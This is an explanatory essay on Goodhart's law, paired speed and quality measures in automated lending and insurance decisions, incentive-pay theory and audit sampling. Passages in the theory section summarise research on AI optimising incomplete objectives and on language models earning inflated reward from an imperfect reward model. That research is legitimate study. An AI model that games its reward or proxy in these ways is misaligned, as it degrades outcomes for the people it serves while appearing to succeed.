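# Speed and quality measures in automated lending and claims decisions: how targets distort them and whether pairing helps

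## Speed measures, quality measures and Goodhart's law

Banks, insurers and public benefit agencies use automated systems to decide whether to lend, whether to pay a claim and whether a household qualifies for support. They judge these systems by *speed measures*, which are figures for how fast or how many decisions come out, such as days to decision, and *quality measures*, which are figures for how good the decisions are, such as the share of loans that borrowers fail to repay. When an organisation rewards speed and neglects quality, the speed figures can improve while the decisions get worse. The common remedy is to report or reward the two together, as *paired measures*, so that people can see when one improves while the other gets worse. How well this works depends a good deal on which measures an organisation pairs and how it responds to the results.

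### One loan and one claim

Suppose a woman applies online for a $15,000 loan to replace her roof. The lender's software confirms her identity, pulls her credit report, and compares her stated income with her bank deposits. A statistical formula called a scoring model then uses this information to estimate the chance that she will stop repaying. If that chance is below a cutoff, the software approves the loan. If it is far above the cutoff, the software declines it. Otherwise, an employee called an underwriter reads the file and decides.

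The lender's system records speed automatically. It logs when the applicant applied, when she got an answer and, if an underwriter opened the file, the *handle time*, which is the time a reviewer spends on one case. Across all applications, the lender can compute its *automation rate*, the share of cases that no human reviews. All these figures are available within hours of the decision. Quality figures come later, and some may never come. It takes years to see whether she repays, and her loan counts toward the default rate for that month's approvals. Before then, an auditor may sample her file and check whether the lender verified her income as its own rules require. The share of audited decisions that broke the rules is the *defect rate*.

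Now suppose a clinic scans a man's knee and bills his health insurer. The insurer's software checks that he was a member on that date, that his policy covers scans, and that the diagnosis on the bill is one for which the insurer accepts a scan. If everything matches, the software pays. A mismatch sends the claim to a nurse or doctor on the insurer's staff, who may refuse payment on the ground that the scan was not medically necessary. (For expensive treatment the insurer often makes the same check beforehand, and this advance decision on whether it will pay goes by the name of *prior authorization*.)

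The speed measures for the claim are much like those for the loan: days from receipt to payment or refusal, handle time, and claims closed per reviewer per day. A claim has no equivalent of default, so no later event shows that a refusal was wrong. The insurer can use audits and appeals to assess quality. If the man contests the refusal and wins, his case counts toward the *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. If he pays the bill himself without appealing, the overturn rate doesn't include his case, which is one of several reasons quality is harder to measure than speed.

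### How much the software decides

Organisations divide the work between software and staff in three main ways, and the same speed figure means something different under each.

In a fully automatic system, the software issues both approvals and refusals, and no employee looks at a case unless somebody complains, so handle time is zero. The quality of the decisions depends on the cutoffs and rules, and a mistake in a rule affects every similar case.

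Many organisations take the more cautious approach of letting software approve cases but leaving refusals to employees. A manager who wants a higher automation rate then has to loosen the approval rules, so the extra mistakes will mostly be bad loans and undeserved payments. Managers can also misread the handle time. As the software takes over the easy files, staff are left with the hard ones, and their average time per case rises even though nobody has slowed down. A manager who mistakes this rise for slackness and demands faster review will be rushing staff on the files that need more time.

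In other systems, the software only recommends and an employee signs off every decision, so the official automation rate is zero. Whether these systems involve useful human judgement depends almost entirely on the handle time, which is how long the reviewer spends on each file. A reviewer who has ten minutes can disagree with the recommendation, but one who has a few seconds can do little more than click to accept it.

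### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of what targets do to measures, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In July 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, presented *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) at a conference in Sydney. The paper describes the new approach to managing money and credit that Britain adopted in 1971 as troublesome in practice. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists the paper as the first to refer to "Goodhart's Law".

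In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person encyclopedia entry, Goodhart recalls that central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more immediate target to guide them. Each chose the monetary aggregate (a particular count of the money in the economy) whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns tended to be in the aggregates that the banks had targeted. This prompted his remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He writes that he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Unlike the Lucas critique, an economic argument from the same period that people change their behaviour when policy changes, his remark had no worked-out theory behind it.

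The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar idea through social research, probably earlier. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more subject it becomes "to corruption pressures" and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

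The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997, online 2009), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

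People use Goodhart's, Campbell's and Strathern's statements as synonyms, but they differ slightly. Goodhart's remark concerns a statistical relationship that stops holding, which can happen without anyone cheating. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) similarly contrasts Goodhart's point that inference breaks down when the rules change with Campbell's focus on participants who exploit the measure. Strathern's sentence says only that days to decision stops being a good guide to how well a lending department works, whereas Campbell's adds that the department itself gets worse. Of the three, Campbell's matters most to borrowers and patients, who have to live with the decisions. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence is also too absolute, since a target can lose some of its value as a measure without losing all of it, and Goodhart only wrote "tend to". The useful quantity is the size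 of the *distortion*, the gap that opens between what a measure shows and what the decisions are worth once people or systems work to improve the measure.

*Goodhart's law* argues that the authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. An insurer that has publicly promised two-day decisions, for example, has little reason to ask how its staff achieve them.

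### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the pattern arises. They define a goal, G, as what the person in charge wants, and a metric, M, as the number that person can see and uses to guide decisions. For a lender, G might be sound loans made promptly and M the number of loans decided per day. A Goodhart effect occurs when pressure to improve M breaks the statistical link between M and G. Most of their examples involve wind speeds and classrooms, but the mechanisms apply fairly well to loans and claims.

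The simplest form, *regressional*, can occur without misconduct or misunderstanding. The metric M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting the highest values of M also selects for lucky noise. A bank that promotes the loan officers with the lowest default rates will promote some who just happened to get reliable borrowers that year. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true advantage is the observed advantage multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)), where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. So if skill and luck contribute equally to the variance in default rates between officers, an officer whose rate is two percentage points below average should be only about one point below average on later loans. Better measurement shrinks this effect but can't eliminate it unless the metric is exact.

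*Extremal* effects appear when pressure moves M beyond the range observed when M looked like a good guide. Among mortgages decided in ten to thirty days, the quick ones may well be those with tidy files and competent staff, but if a lender pushes for decisions in ten minutes, nobody can check the payslips. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where a rule of thumb was always too simple from cases where the way things work changes beyond some boundary, and the loss of payslip checks is an example of the second.

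In *causal* cases, the person in charge changes the metric directly, which breaks its link with the goal. For example, an insurer might notice that claims settled within two days rarely end in dispute, because complete paperwork makes a claim both quick to settle and easy to get right. If the insurer then orders staff to settle every claim within two days, the order doesn't make the paperwork more complete.

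*Adversarial* effects come from other people with goals of their own. A mortgage broker who learns the income at which a lender's software approves automatically can enter that income, whatever the applicant earns. Sometimes the organisation's own reward creates the motive, as when a claims examiner paid a bonus for each closed case refuses complicated claims without reading them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. They treat the story as doubtful history.

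*Gaming*, which means raising a measure without improving what it stands for, comes from the adversarial mechanism. A lender with no dishonest brokers or employees would still face the other mechanisms. The taxonomy also still applies when an organisation adds a second metric. Manheim and Garrabrant use a single metric for simplicity, but they say that several metrics together follow similar dynamics.

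Several of these problems occurred at once in English hospitals in the 2000s, after the government set targets for emergency department waiting times. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises Bevan and Hood's findings. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency room. Some made patients wait in queues of ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90 percent of patients were seen in under four hours, but in surveys only 69 percent said they had been. This gap suggests that the official figure was partly false. The cancelled operations are a separate problem, and a worse one for anyone relying on the target, because the emergency room may really have become faster by taking staff from patients whom the target did not cover. Bevan and Hood call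 this an output distortion.

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting it to improve some measure, so that measure is a target from the start, as Thomas and Uminsky point out. A lender may therefore have a scoring model tuned to one measure and managers pursuing another, and each can drift from the lender's goal separately.

### Grove's paired indicators

The advice to pair measures is usually traced to *High Output Management* (1983) by Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel. Grove wrote that indicators direct attention to what they monitor, much as a cyclist tends to steer toward whatever he is looking at. A manager who starts watching inventory will reduce it, which is good until stock is so low that a small change in demand causes shortages. Grove recommended pairing indicators "so that together both effect and counter-effect are measured", for example by tracking both inventory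 levels and the number of shortages. For software, he paired the completion date with the finished program's capability, to discourage both endless perfecting and rushing out a program that doesn't work.

Grove thought pairing measures was most useful in administrative work. In an example close to claims handling, he said an accounts payable department should count both the vouchers it processes and the errors that auditors or suppliers find. He expected monitoring both to keep work in "the optimum middle ground".

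Pairing speed and quality measures shows a manager the trade-off between them, but not the right balance. Suppose a team decides 100 claims a day with a 4 percent defect rate, and under pressure moves to 160 a day with a 10 percent defect rate. Good decisions rise from 96 to 144 and bad ones from 4 to 16. With 48 more good decisions and 12 more bad ones, the change is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad decision is less than four times the benefit of a good one. Somebody has to judge whether it is, and the answer would be very different for a wrongly refused operation than for a small overpayment on a dental bill.

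Grove based the advice on his experience at Intel and presented no test of it. He also recommended using the indicators to compare groups that do the same job in different buildings, and praised the effect of this competition on motivation. But the competition also gives every group a reason to make both numbers look good, including the error count.

Manheim is more cautious about adding metrics. Extra metrics can make gaming harder, because different metrics tend to require different and conflicting behaviour. But each new metric can be gamed in new ways, and adding metrics helps little if the same trick works on all of them. For example, testing pupils in more subjects does not protect against pupils who cheat on tests. The equivalent in a claims department would be a reviewer who pastes a standard justification into every file, which closes cases quickly and also supplies the documentation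 that auditors look for. This is *displacement*, distortion that moves from the measured quantity to an unmeasured one or, as here, to the quality measure itself.

Manheim also discusses using a metric as a minimum instead of maximising it. With paired measures, this becomes a *quality floor*, a minimum quality score that staff must reach before they are rewarded for speed. This relieves some of the pressure, though people may become complacent once they reach the floor. Time limits can also backfire. Manheim cites the safety specialist Steven Shorrock on airlines, which treated the legal maximum for crew duty hours as a target when scheduling. Similarly, if a rule allows insurers thirty days to decide, a department that used to take twelve days could start taking twenty-nine.

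### Three situations that look alike

A case in which decisions got faster but worse may or may not be evidence about pairing speed and quality measures, depending on what the organisation was doing about quality at the time.

Some organisations don't measure quality. A lender might sell its loans within weeks of making them and audit none. If its lending deteriorates, that is evidence that unmeasured quality suffers under pressure for speed, but not evidence against pairing speed measures with quality measures, because the lender had no quality measure.

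Other organisations measure quality but give it no weight. Auditors report a defect rate to a committee every quarter, but bonuses still depend on claims closed. This can look like a paired system because both numbers appear on the same page. In Grove's inventory example, however, the count of shortages is useful only because a manager who sees it rise then buys more stock. If an employee with an excellent speed figure and a poor defect rate still gets a bonus, quality has no weight.

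Pairing gets a proper test only where both the speed and quality measures carry rewards or penalties. How quality counts also matters. Formal models of incentive pay give reasons to expect different behaviour when quality determines a tenth of the bonus, when it determines half, and when it is a minimum standard. Once pay depends on the defect rate, staff have a motive to improve it by whatever means are easiest, so a good figure becomes weaker evidence of good decisions. To tell real improvement from displacement, an investigator needs a check that carries no reward for the staff, such as the patient surveys in the English hospitals.

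## Theory: what happens when one measure is rewarded, and when two are

Staff who earn a bonus for each claim they close will spend their time closing claims. Economists worked out many of the consequences in the 1990s, and computer scientists have since proved related results about software that pursues an incomplete objective. Both groups found conditions under which a second measure corrects the resulting distortion, but those conditions are stricter than Grove's advice to pair indicators suggests.

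### Two tasks and one good measure

The standard economic model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't observe the effort and sees only signals, each of which equals the effort on a task plus random noise. Pay is a fixed sum plus each signal multiplied by its own rate. The best rates maximise the value of the work minus both the employee's cost of effort and a premium that compensates for uncertain pay.

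Suppose a claims reviewer has two tasks, working fast and checking carefully, and the employer can measure only speed. The best rate of pay for speed is then

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on speed and on checking, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on speed raises the reviewer's cost of further effort on checking. It is positive when the tasks compete, for instance for hours in the same working day. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how steeply the cost of each task rises, r is the reviewer's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the speed measure.

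The numerator is the value of extra speed minus the value of the checking it displaces. If both tasks are worth 1 at the margin, C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half and there is no noise, the best rate is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If checking is worth 3, the best rate is −0.5, which means charging reviewers for being fast. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if staff can slow down without effort, the best rate can be zero, even if the employer measures speed perfectly. When the tasks help each other, as when reading a file closely helps a reviewer find the deciding fact sooner, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate for speed is higher.

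They also prove a more extreme result, using home repairs as an example. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much care goes into the details. If the builder can shift effort freely between the two and a careless job is worthless, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all effort into finishing on time. A fixed fee is therefore best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. The proof also assumes that people do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. This seems fair for many salaried underwriters, but it has no obvious counterpart in software, which does only what its objective and rules make it do.

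Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from how firms pay people. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality closely. These patterns fit the theory, but they are observations about contracts, and some of them could have other explanations.

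Besides weakening rewards, an employer in the model can restrict how staff spend their time, or split the job so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. For example, a lender could pay one employee per file to collect documents and pay another a fixed salary to judge them. Splitting the job helps only if the tasks can be separated, and it fails if the person collecting the documents is the one best placed to notice a forged payslip.

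### An illustrative example with ten units of effort

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a second measure can help or hurt. A department has ten units of effort to split between speed (s), checking (c) and gaming (g), such as pasting stock justifications into files. The true value of its decisions is √s + √c, so each further unit of effort on speed or checking adds less than the one before. Its speed score is √s. Its quality score is √c + k√g, where k is how strongly gaming raises the score relative to checking. When k is 2, the first unit of gaming adds twice as much to the quality score as the first unit of checking, but adds nothing to the true value. The true value is highest, at 4.47, when the department puts five units into speed and five into checking.

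Let the reward be the speed score plus w times the quality score. The department earns most when the last sliver of effort pays equally well everywhere, and with square roots this means dividing effort between speed, checking and gaming in the proportions 1 : w² : w²k². The true value is then

V = √10 × (1 + w) / √(1 + w²(1 + k²))

With no weight on quality, the department puts all ten units of effort into speed and the value is 3.16. With equal weights (w = 1) and no way to game, it reaches the ideal value of 4.47. If k is 1, it splits its effort equally among speed, checking and gaming, and the value is 3.65, still better than rewarding speed alone. If k is 2, it spends 6.67 units on gaming and 1.67 each on speed and checking, and the value is 2.58. Equal weights become worse than rewarding speed alone once k exceeds √2, about 1.41.

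A manager who saw only the scores would draw the opposite conclusion, because the department where k is 2 makes the worst decisions but has the highest quality score, 6.45, compared with 2.24 in the honest department.

Some weight on quality still helps. Under the formula, value is highest when w is 1/(1 + k²). For k = 2, this weight is 0.2 and raises the value to 3.46. Any weight below 2/k² beats rewarding speed alone. When staff do no checking, the first bit of checking is very valuable, and a small reward is enough to get them to do it while leading them to put only a little effort into gaming.

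This result depends on the square roots. Suppose instead that checking and gaming were interchangeable ways to raise the quality score, as they would be if the score were √(c + 2g). Gaming would always take less effort, so nobody would check anything, and any effort that the quality reward drew away from speed would be wasted. A small quality reward therefore helps only if some real checking remains the easiest way to earn at least part of the score.

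The example also shows why fixed pay can be the better choice. Staff who put all ten units into speed produce less value than staff on a fixed salary who willingly supply more than five units and split them evenly between speed and checking because their manager asks them to.

### When a second measure restores the balance

Accounting researchers turned this reasoning into a general rule for weighting measures. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, restates the solution that Feltham and Xie published in 1994. The list d records how much each activity adds to true value, and the table Y records how much each activity adds to each measure. For employees who don't mind risk, the best weights are

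(Y′Y)⁻¹Y′d

which is the formula for fitting a line to data by least squares. It finds the combination of the available measures that comes closest to the true value. In the ten-unit example, one can count each activity by the square root of its effort. True value is then (1, 1, 0), the speed score is (1, 0, 0) and the quality score is (0, 1, k), and the formula returns a weight of 1 for speed and 1/(1 + k²) for quality.

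If true value and the rewarded score are drawn as arrows, the angle between them shows how closely they align. The economist George Baker proposed the cosine of that angle as a metric. In the example, the value achieved is 4.47 times this cosine. The angle is 45 degrees when speed alone is rewarded, about 55 degrees with equal weights and k = 2, and about 39 degrees with the best weights. Adding a second measure helps if it makes the angle smaller.

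Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by how badly it misdirects effort and how much risk it imposes on the employee. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that in the simplest version of the model the surplus equals the ideal surplus multiplied by one factor for direction and another for precision. Noise in a quality measure therefore lowers the weight it should get. For staff with risk aversion r and a quality score with noise variance σ², the weight in the example would fall from 1/(1 + k²) to 1/(1 + k² + rσ²). On this reasoning, an insurer that audits only a handful of files per reviewer should tie less pay to the defect rate because it is noisy, even if nobody games it.

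A measure that is poorly aligned with the employer's interests can serve the employer better than a perfectly aligned one. Budde's 2006 paper gives a case with two tasks that make each other easier, where only the first directly benefits the employer. One measure responds only to that task, while the other counts both tasks equally and has twice the noise variance. If the employee is sufficiently averse to risk, the employer gains more from the second measure, because its stronger response to effort outweighs the noise and the interaction between the tasks corrects some, but not all, of the misdirected effort. Datar, Kulp and Lambert find in *Balancing Performance Measures* (2001) that making a measure more sensitive to an employee's actions doesn't necessarily increase its weight in the best contract, even if the measure is perfectly aligned with the firm's results. A manager therefore can't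 find the right weights by considering each measure separately.

Budde's 2007 paper gives a precise condition for full repair. It defines a set of measures as *balanced* if no change in behaviour can move one measure while leaving the other measures and the true value unchanged. If the set is balanced, the employee doesn't mind risk and the contract can use every measure, the right weights produce the ideal effort. Gaming breaks the condition. In the example, when k is above zero, a department can spend effort on gaming and raise its quality score without changing its speed score or true value.

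A third measure could therefore restore the value that better weights can't. If auditors could count the pasted justifications, and staff couldn't manipulate that count, the employer could reward speed and quality equally and deduct k points for each point of gaming. The deduction would exactly cancel the gain from gaming, and the value would return to 4.47. This would be hard to do, because the auditors would have to catch the gaming that staff actually do and know how much it inflates the score.

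Budde also shows that if no measure in the balanced set is redundant and the employer can't write one of them into an enforceable contract, no formula based on the rest produces the ideal effort. This is a problem for lenders and insurers, because the measure they most want to use may be one they can't verify by the time they pay the bonus.

### Objectives that leave something out

The economic models assume a person with limited effort and some dislike of risk. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine that keeps improving its objective for as long as it can. In their model, people care about L features of the world but give the machine an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so nobody can raise every feature at once.

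Their first theorem is that if the machine settles, every feature missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an omitted feature were above its minimum, the machine could still improve its score by lowering that feature and using the freed resources to raise one that counts, so it would not yet have settled. In the ten-unit example, checking falls to zero when only speed counts.

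That may not be harmful overall, since the gain in speed might be worth more than the checking. The second theorem gives conditions under which continued optimisation eventually drives total value below any given level. Roughly, this happens if pushing the world too far in any direction is impossible or undesirable, and some omitted feature can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed that has four valuable features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. An objective covering the first two improves overall value for a while and then reduces it. They tried every pair of features as the objective and got an eventual loss each time.

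The theorem holds for any J below L, so it can still apply when measures are paired. Adding a quality measure to a speed measure raises J from one to two. If people also care whether refusal letters are clear or whether similar applicants get similar answers, the theorem still applies, and those features are now at risk. This is a formal version of displacement. The harm depends on how far the omitted features can fall, which varies a lot between decisions. A wrong decision on a small dental claim does limited harm, but a wrongly refused operation can lead to a death.

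Two remedies work in the model. The first is to make the machine hold every feature the objective leaves out at its current level, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This resembles a quality floor, but a floor protects one measured feature, and the proof requires protecting all the omitted ones. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers the features that matter most at the time, relative to the resources needed to improve them. Value then rises at each step, provided the machine doesn't waste resources or change things too quickly for people to respond. That last condition is hard to meet in lending, where software can approve thousands of loans before the first one defaults.

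### Errors with heavy tails

Harm can come from selecting the top scorers out of many candidates, as well as from moving effort away from something valuable. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) start from the regressional case, in which the measure M is the goal G plus an independent error, and examine what happens to G among the candidates with the highest M. A lender makes a similar selection when it tests hundreds of versions of a scoring model and keeps the one that scores highest.

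The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, or how often extreme errors occur. With bell-curve errors, the link between M and G weakens among top scorers, but extremely slowly. With power-law errors, where huge errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve, choosing the highest scores can mean choosing the largest errors. In one of their cases, where the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, the average value of the goal rises as selection becomes stricter, then drops sharply and ends where it would have been with no selection.

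El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, one shouldn't select more strictly than the top 49 percent. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their corresponding approximation for bell-curve errors allows much stricter selection, down to about one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. So a strong correlation in past data is little help in deciding how strictly to select on a measure unless one also knows about the extreme errors.

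They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user and misjudges how habit-forming the content is. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The version that does best on the measure scores 986 on the goal, while the best version scores 56,539. This toy model shows that choosing the version with the best measure can lead to a very poor result even when the measure and the goal are well correlated, though they don't claim that it proves anything about real systems.

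It is doubtful that goal and error are independent when people game a measure, because the worst files have the most to gain from being made to look better. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising under selection even as its correlation with the measure fades, which they call benign. They also construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting on the measure then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the earlier results suggest. Predicting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing which cases the errors fall on as well as the shape of the tail. They leave combining several measures to future work, so their results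 don't establish that pairing solves the problem.

A related problem can arise when training language models. A second model, called a reward model, often estimates what people prefer, and the model being trained is rewarded according to that estimate and penalised for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the estimate's errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn unlimited reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty in the right way improves true usefulness without limit. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward might not be.

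The strength of the optimiser also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use a much simpler proxy and still improve on present performance, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives rests on quite different reasoning, but in both, an imperfect measure can be useful if it isn't optimised too strongly.

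### Three ways to pair

An organisation with a speed measure and a quality measure can add them together, set a minimum (a floor) for one, or just display both. The table gives the true value of the decisions in the ten-unit example under each arrangement. The floor is a quality score of 2.24, which an honest department achieves at the ideal split.

| Arrangement | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
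| Reward speed, display quality | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Equal weights | 4.47 | 3.65 | 2.58 |
| Quality weight of 1/(1 + k²) | 4.47 | 3.87 | 3.46 |
| Reward speed above a quality floor of 2.24 | 4.47 | 3.86 | 3.45 |

**A weighted sum** fixes how much speed can make up for a loss of quality, and vice versa. It encourages an optimiser to keep pursuing whichever points are easiest to earn, whether they come from checking or from gaming. Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who devised the balanced scorecard (a management report that puts non-financial measures next to financial ones), worried that under such formulas people would be paid well for excelling on a few measures while failing on others. Budde argued in a 2007 paper that with a balanced set of measures and the right weights, this happens only by chance. That is correct within the model, but an employer who doesn't know how easily staff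 can game the quality score can't find the right weights, and equal weights do badly when gaming is easy.

**With a quality floor**, an optimiser reaches the minimum with as little effort as possible and puts the rest into speed. This works well in the example. With k at 2, the department spends only one unit of effort on the floor, 0.2 on checking and 0.8 on gaming, and the other nine on speed. It stops gaming once it reaches the floor because a higher quality score earns nothing. The employer set this floor without knowing k and got within 0.02 of the result that ideal weights would have achieved. Even if gaming were much easier, the floor would never do worse than rewarding speed alone.

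The advantage disappears if the floor is too high. Without gaming, the department in the example cannot score above 3.16 on quality, even if it spends all its effort on checking, so a higher floor forces staff to game. With k at 2, a floor above about 5.3 leaves the department worse off than if it had ignored quality. A manager could easily set such a floor by looking at last year's inflated scores and asking for a small improvement.

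The example also leaves out chance, which changes how thresholds work. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, study employees who can make their results more variable without changing the average. To discourage this, the employer must avoid schemes in which a rise in results adds more to pay than an equal fall would take away. A threshold does this for a team that expects to finish slightly below it. That team has little to lose from a gamble, such as sending a small and unrepresentative batch of files to the auditors. The argument extends to employees who can shift results between periods, so a team that has already cleared the floor might hold its difficult claims until next quarter. Barron and colleagues find that a simple proportional reward is best when employees don't mind risk and can't be paid less than some minimum.

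Thresholds do better under other assumptions. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, model fund managers who choose their portfolio's risk, and find that under general conditions the best contract pays a fixed bonus when the return exceeds a threshold. The two models differ in what risks people can take and how those risks affect average results. In a claims department, the main objection to a floor is much weaker if reviewers can't influence which files the auditors see.

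A quality floor also limits the damage from heavy-tailed errors. With a weighted sum, one greatly inflated quality score can make a bad scoring model rank first, whereas with a floor that score counts the same as one that barely passes. The bad model can still rank first on speed, however, if it is fast because it skips the checks.

**Displaying the quality score without rewarding it** gives an optimiser no reason to change anything. Software tuned for speed will carry on as before, and in the example the value stays at 3.16 whatever k is. Staff also have no reason to fake the score, which makes it better evidence than a rewarded one. In the example the score would be zero, which is accurate, but nobody is checking it. Any benefit has to come from the people who read the score. Kaplan and Norton thought a scorecard would let senior managers see whether one area had improved at another's expense,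 and they suggested that managers use discretion in rewarding staff for the results.

Discretion has weaknesses too. Budde (2007) shows that staff can rely on such informal rewards only if the employer cares enough about the future to keep its word when paying is inconvenient. Budde also cites a field study by Ittner, Larcker and Meyer of a large financial services company, where managers who could choose the weights gave most of the weight to financial measures. And if managers do respond consistently to the quality score, staff will learn to expect a reward for it and will again have a motive to game it.

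## Measurement: why quality is harder to see than speed

An employer has to measure quality before it can reward it, set a floor for it or display it. Speed can be measured immediately for every case, but quality scores arrive late, usually cover only a sample, and leave out some decisions entirely. A lender can wait for late results and pay for bigger samples, but it still can't observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, because it made no loan.

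### Waiting for loans to default

Most bad loans take months to default, so a new loan looks fine whatever its quality. A lender that is growing quickly has mostly new loans, which can make its default rate misleadingly low.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 three-year loans that have just ended. One percent defaulted in the first year and 6 percent by the end. The lender then drops some checks to speed up approvals and makes 30,000 new three-year loans, of which 2 percent will default in the first year and 12 percent by the end. A year later, it has 600 defaults from the old loans and 600 from the new ones. That is 1,200 out of 40,000, so the overall default rate has fallen from 6 percent to 3 percent, even though the new loans are twice as likely to default. When the new loans end two years later, the overall rate will be 10.5 percent.

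Comparing loans of the same age correctly shows that the new loans are defaulting at twice the first-year rate of the old ones. But the lender has to wait a year to find out, and by then it has made the loans and probably paid the bonuses.

Researchers can avoid the problem by studying old loans. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on estimating risk when some outcomes are missing, uses applications made in 2012 to the American online lender LendingClub and excludes loans whose outcome was still open. A manager can't do this with last quarter's loans, because nearly all of them would be excluded, leaving only the few that borrowers had already defaulted on or repaid early.

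### What an audit of 200 files can show

Audits give faster results, because an auditor can check a file the week after the decision. They also cost staff time, so most departments would check only a sample. If auditors draw 200 files at random and find that 10 broke the rules, the estimated defect rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points either way. The true rate could easily be 2 percent or 8 percent. As long as the sample is a small share of all cases, the margin hardly depends on how many cases the department decides, so a small lender needs nearly as big an audit as a large one.

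It is even harder to tell whether quality has changed. If the next audit finds 16 bad files out of 200, the estimated defect rate has risen from 5 to 8 percent, but the margin of error on the difference between the two audits is almost 5 points, so the rise may be chance. The software times every case, so a fall in average handle time from twelve minutes to eleven over the same period is exact. To get the margin on the defect rate down to one point, auditors would need to review about 1,800 files. At half an hour per file, that would take roughly 900 hours instead of 100.

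Audit figures for individual staff are even less reliable. If 20 reviewers share the 200 audited files, each has only ten. A reviewer who gets 15 percent of files wrong has about a 20 percent chance of a clean audit, while one who gets 5 percent wrong has about a 40 percent chance of at least one defect. A bonus for clean audits would therefore miss many careful reviewers and reward some careless ones. In the economic models of pay, this noise lowers the weight an employer should give to quality.

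### Borrowers who never got a loan

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) describes data in which earlier human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or *label* in machine learning. In the paper's bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if the judge releases him. Similarly, a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan.

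Wrongful refusals are much harder to detect than wrongful approvals. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use software for very small loans. He compared the software's recommendations with loan officers' past decisions. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but when an officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. D'Amour points out that the visible mistakes mostly cost the lender money, while the invisible ones mostly hurt the applicant.

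This creates a problem for pairing speed and quality measures. Suppose a lender rewards its lending department for quick decisions and a low default rate. The department can improve both by having the software instantly refuse every borderline applicant, but neither measure counts the loss of applicants who would have repaid. The lender would have to notice that loss some other way, for example through falling loan volume.

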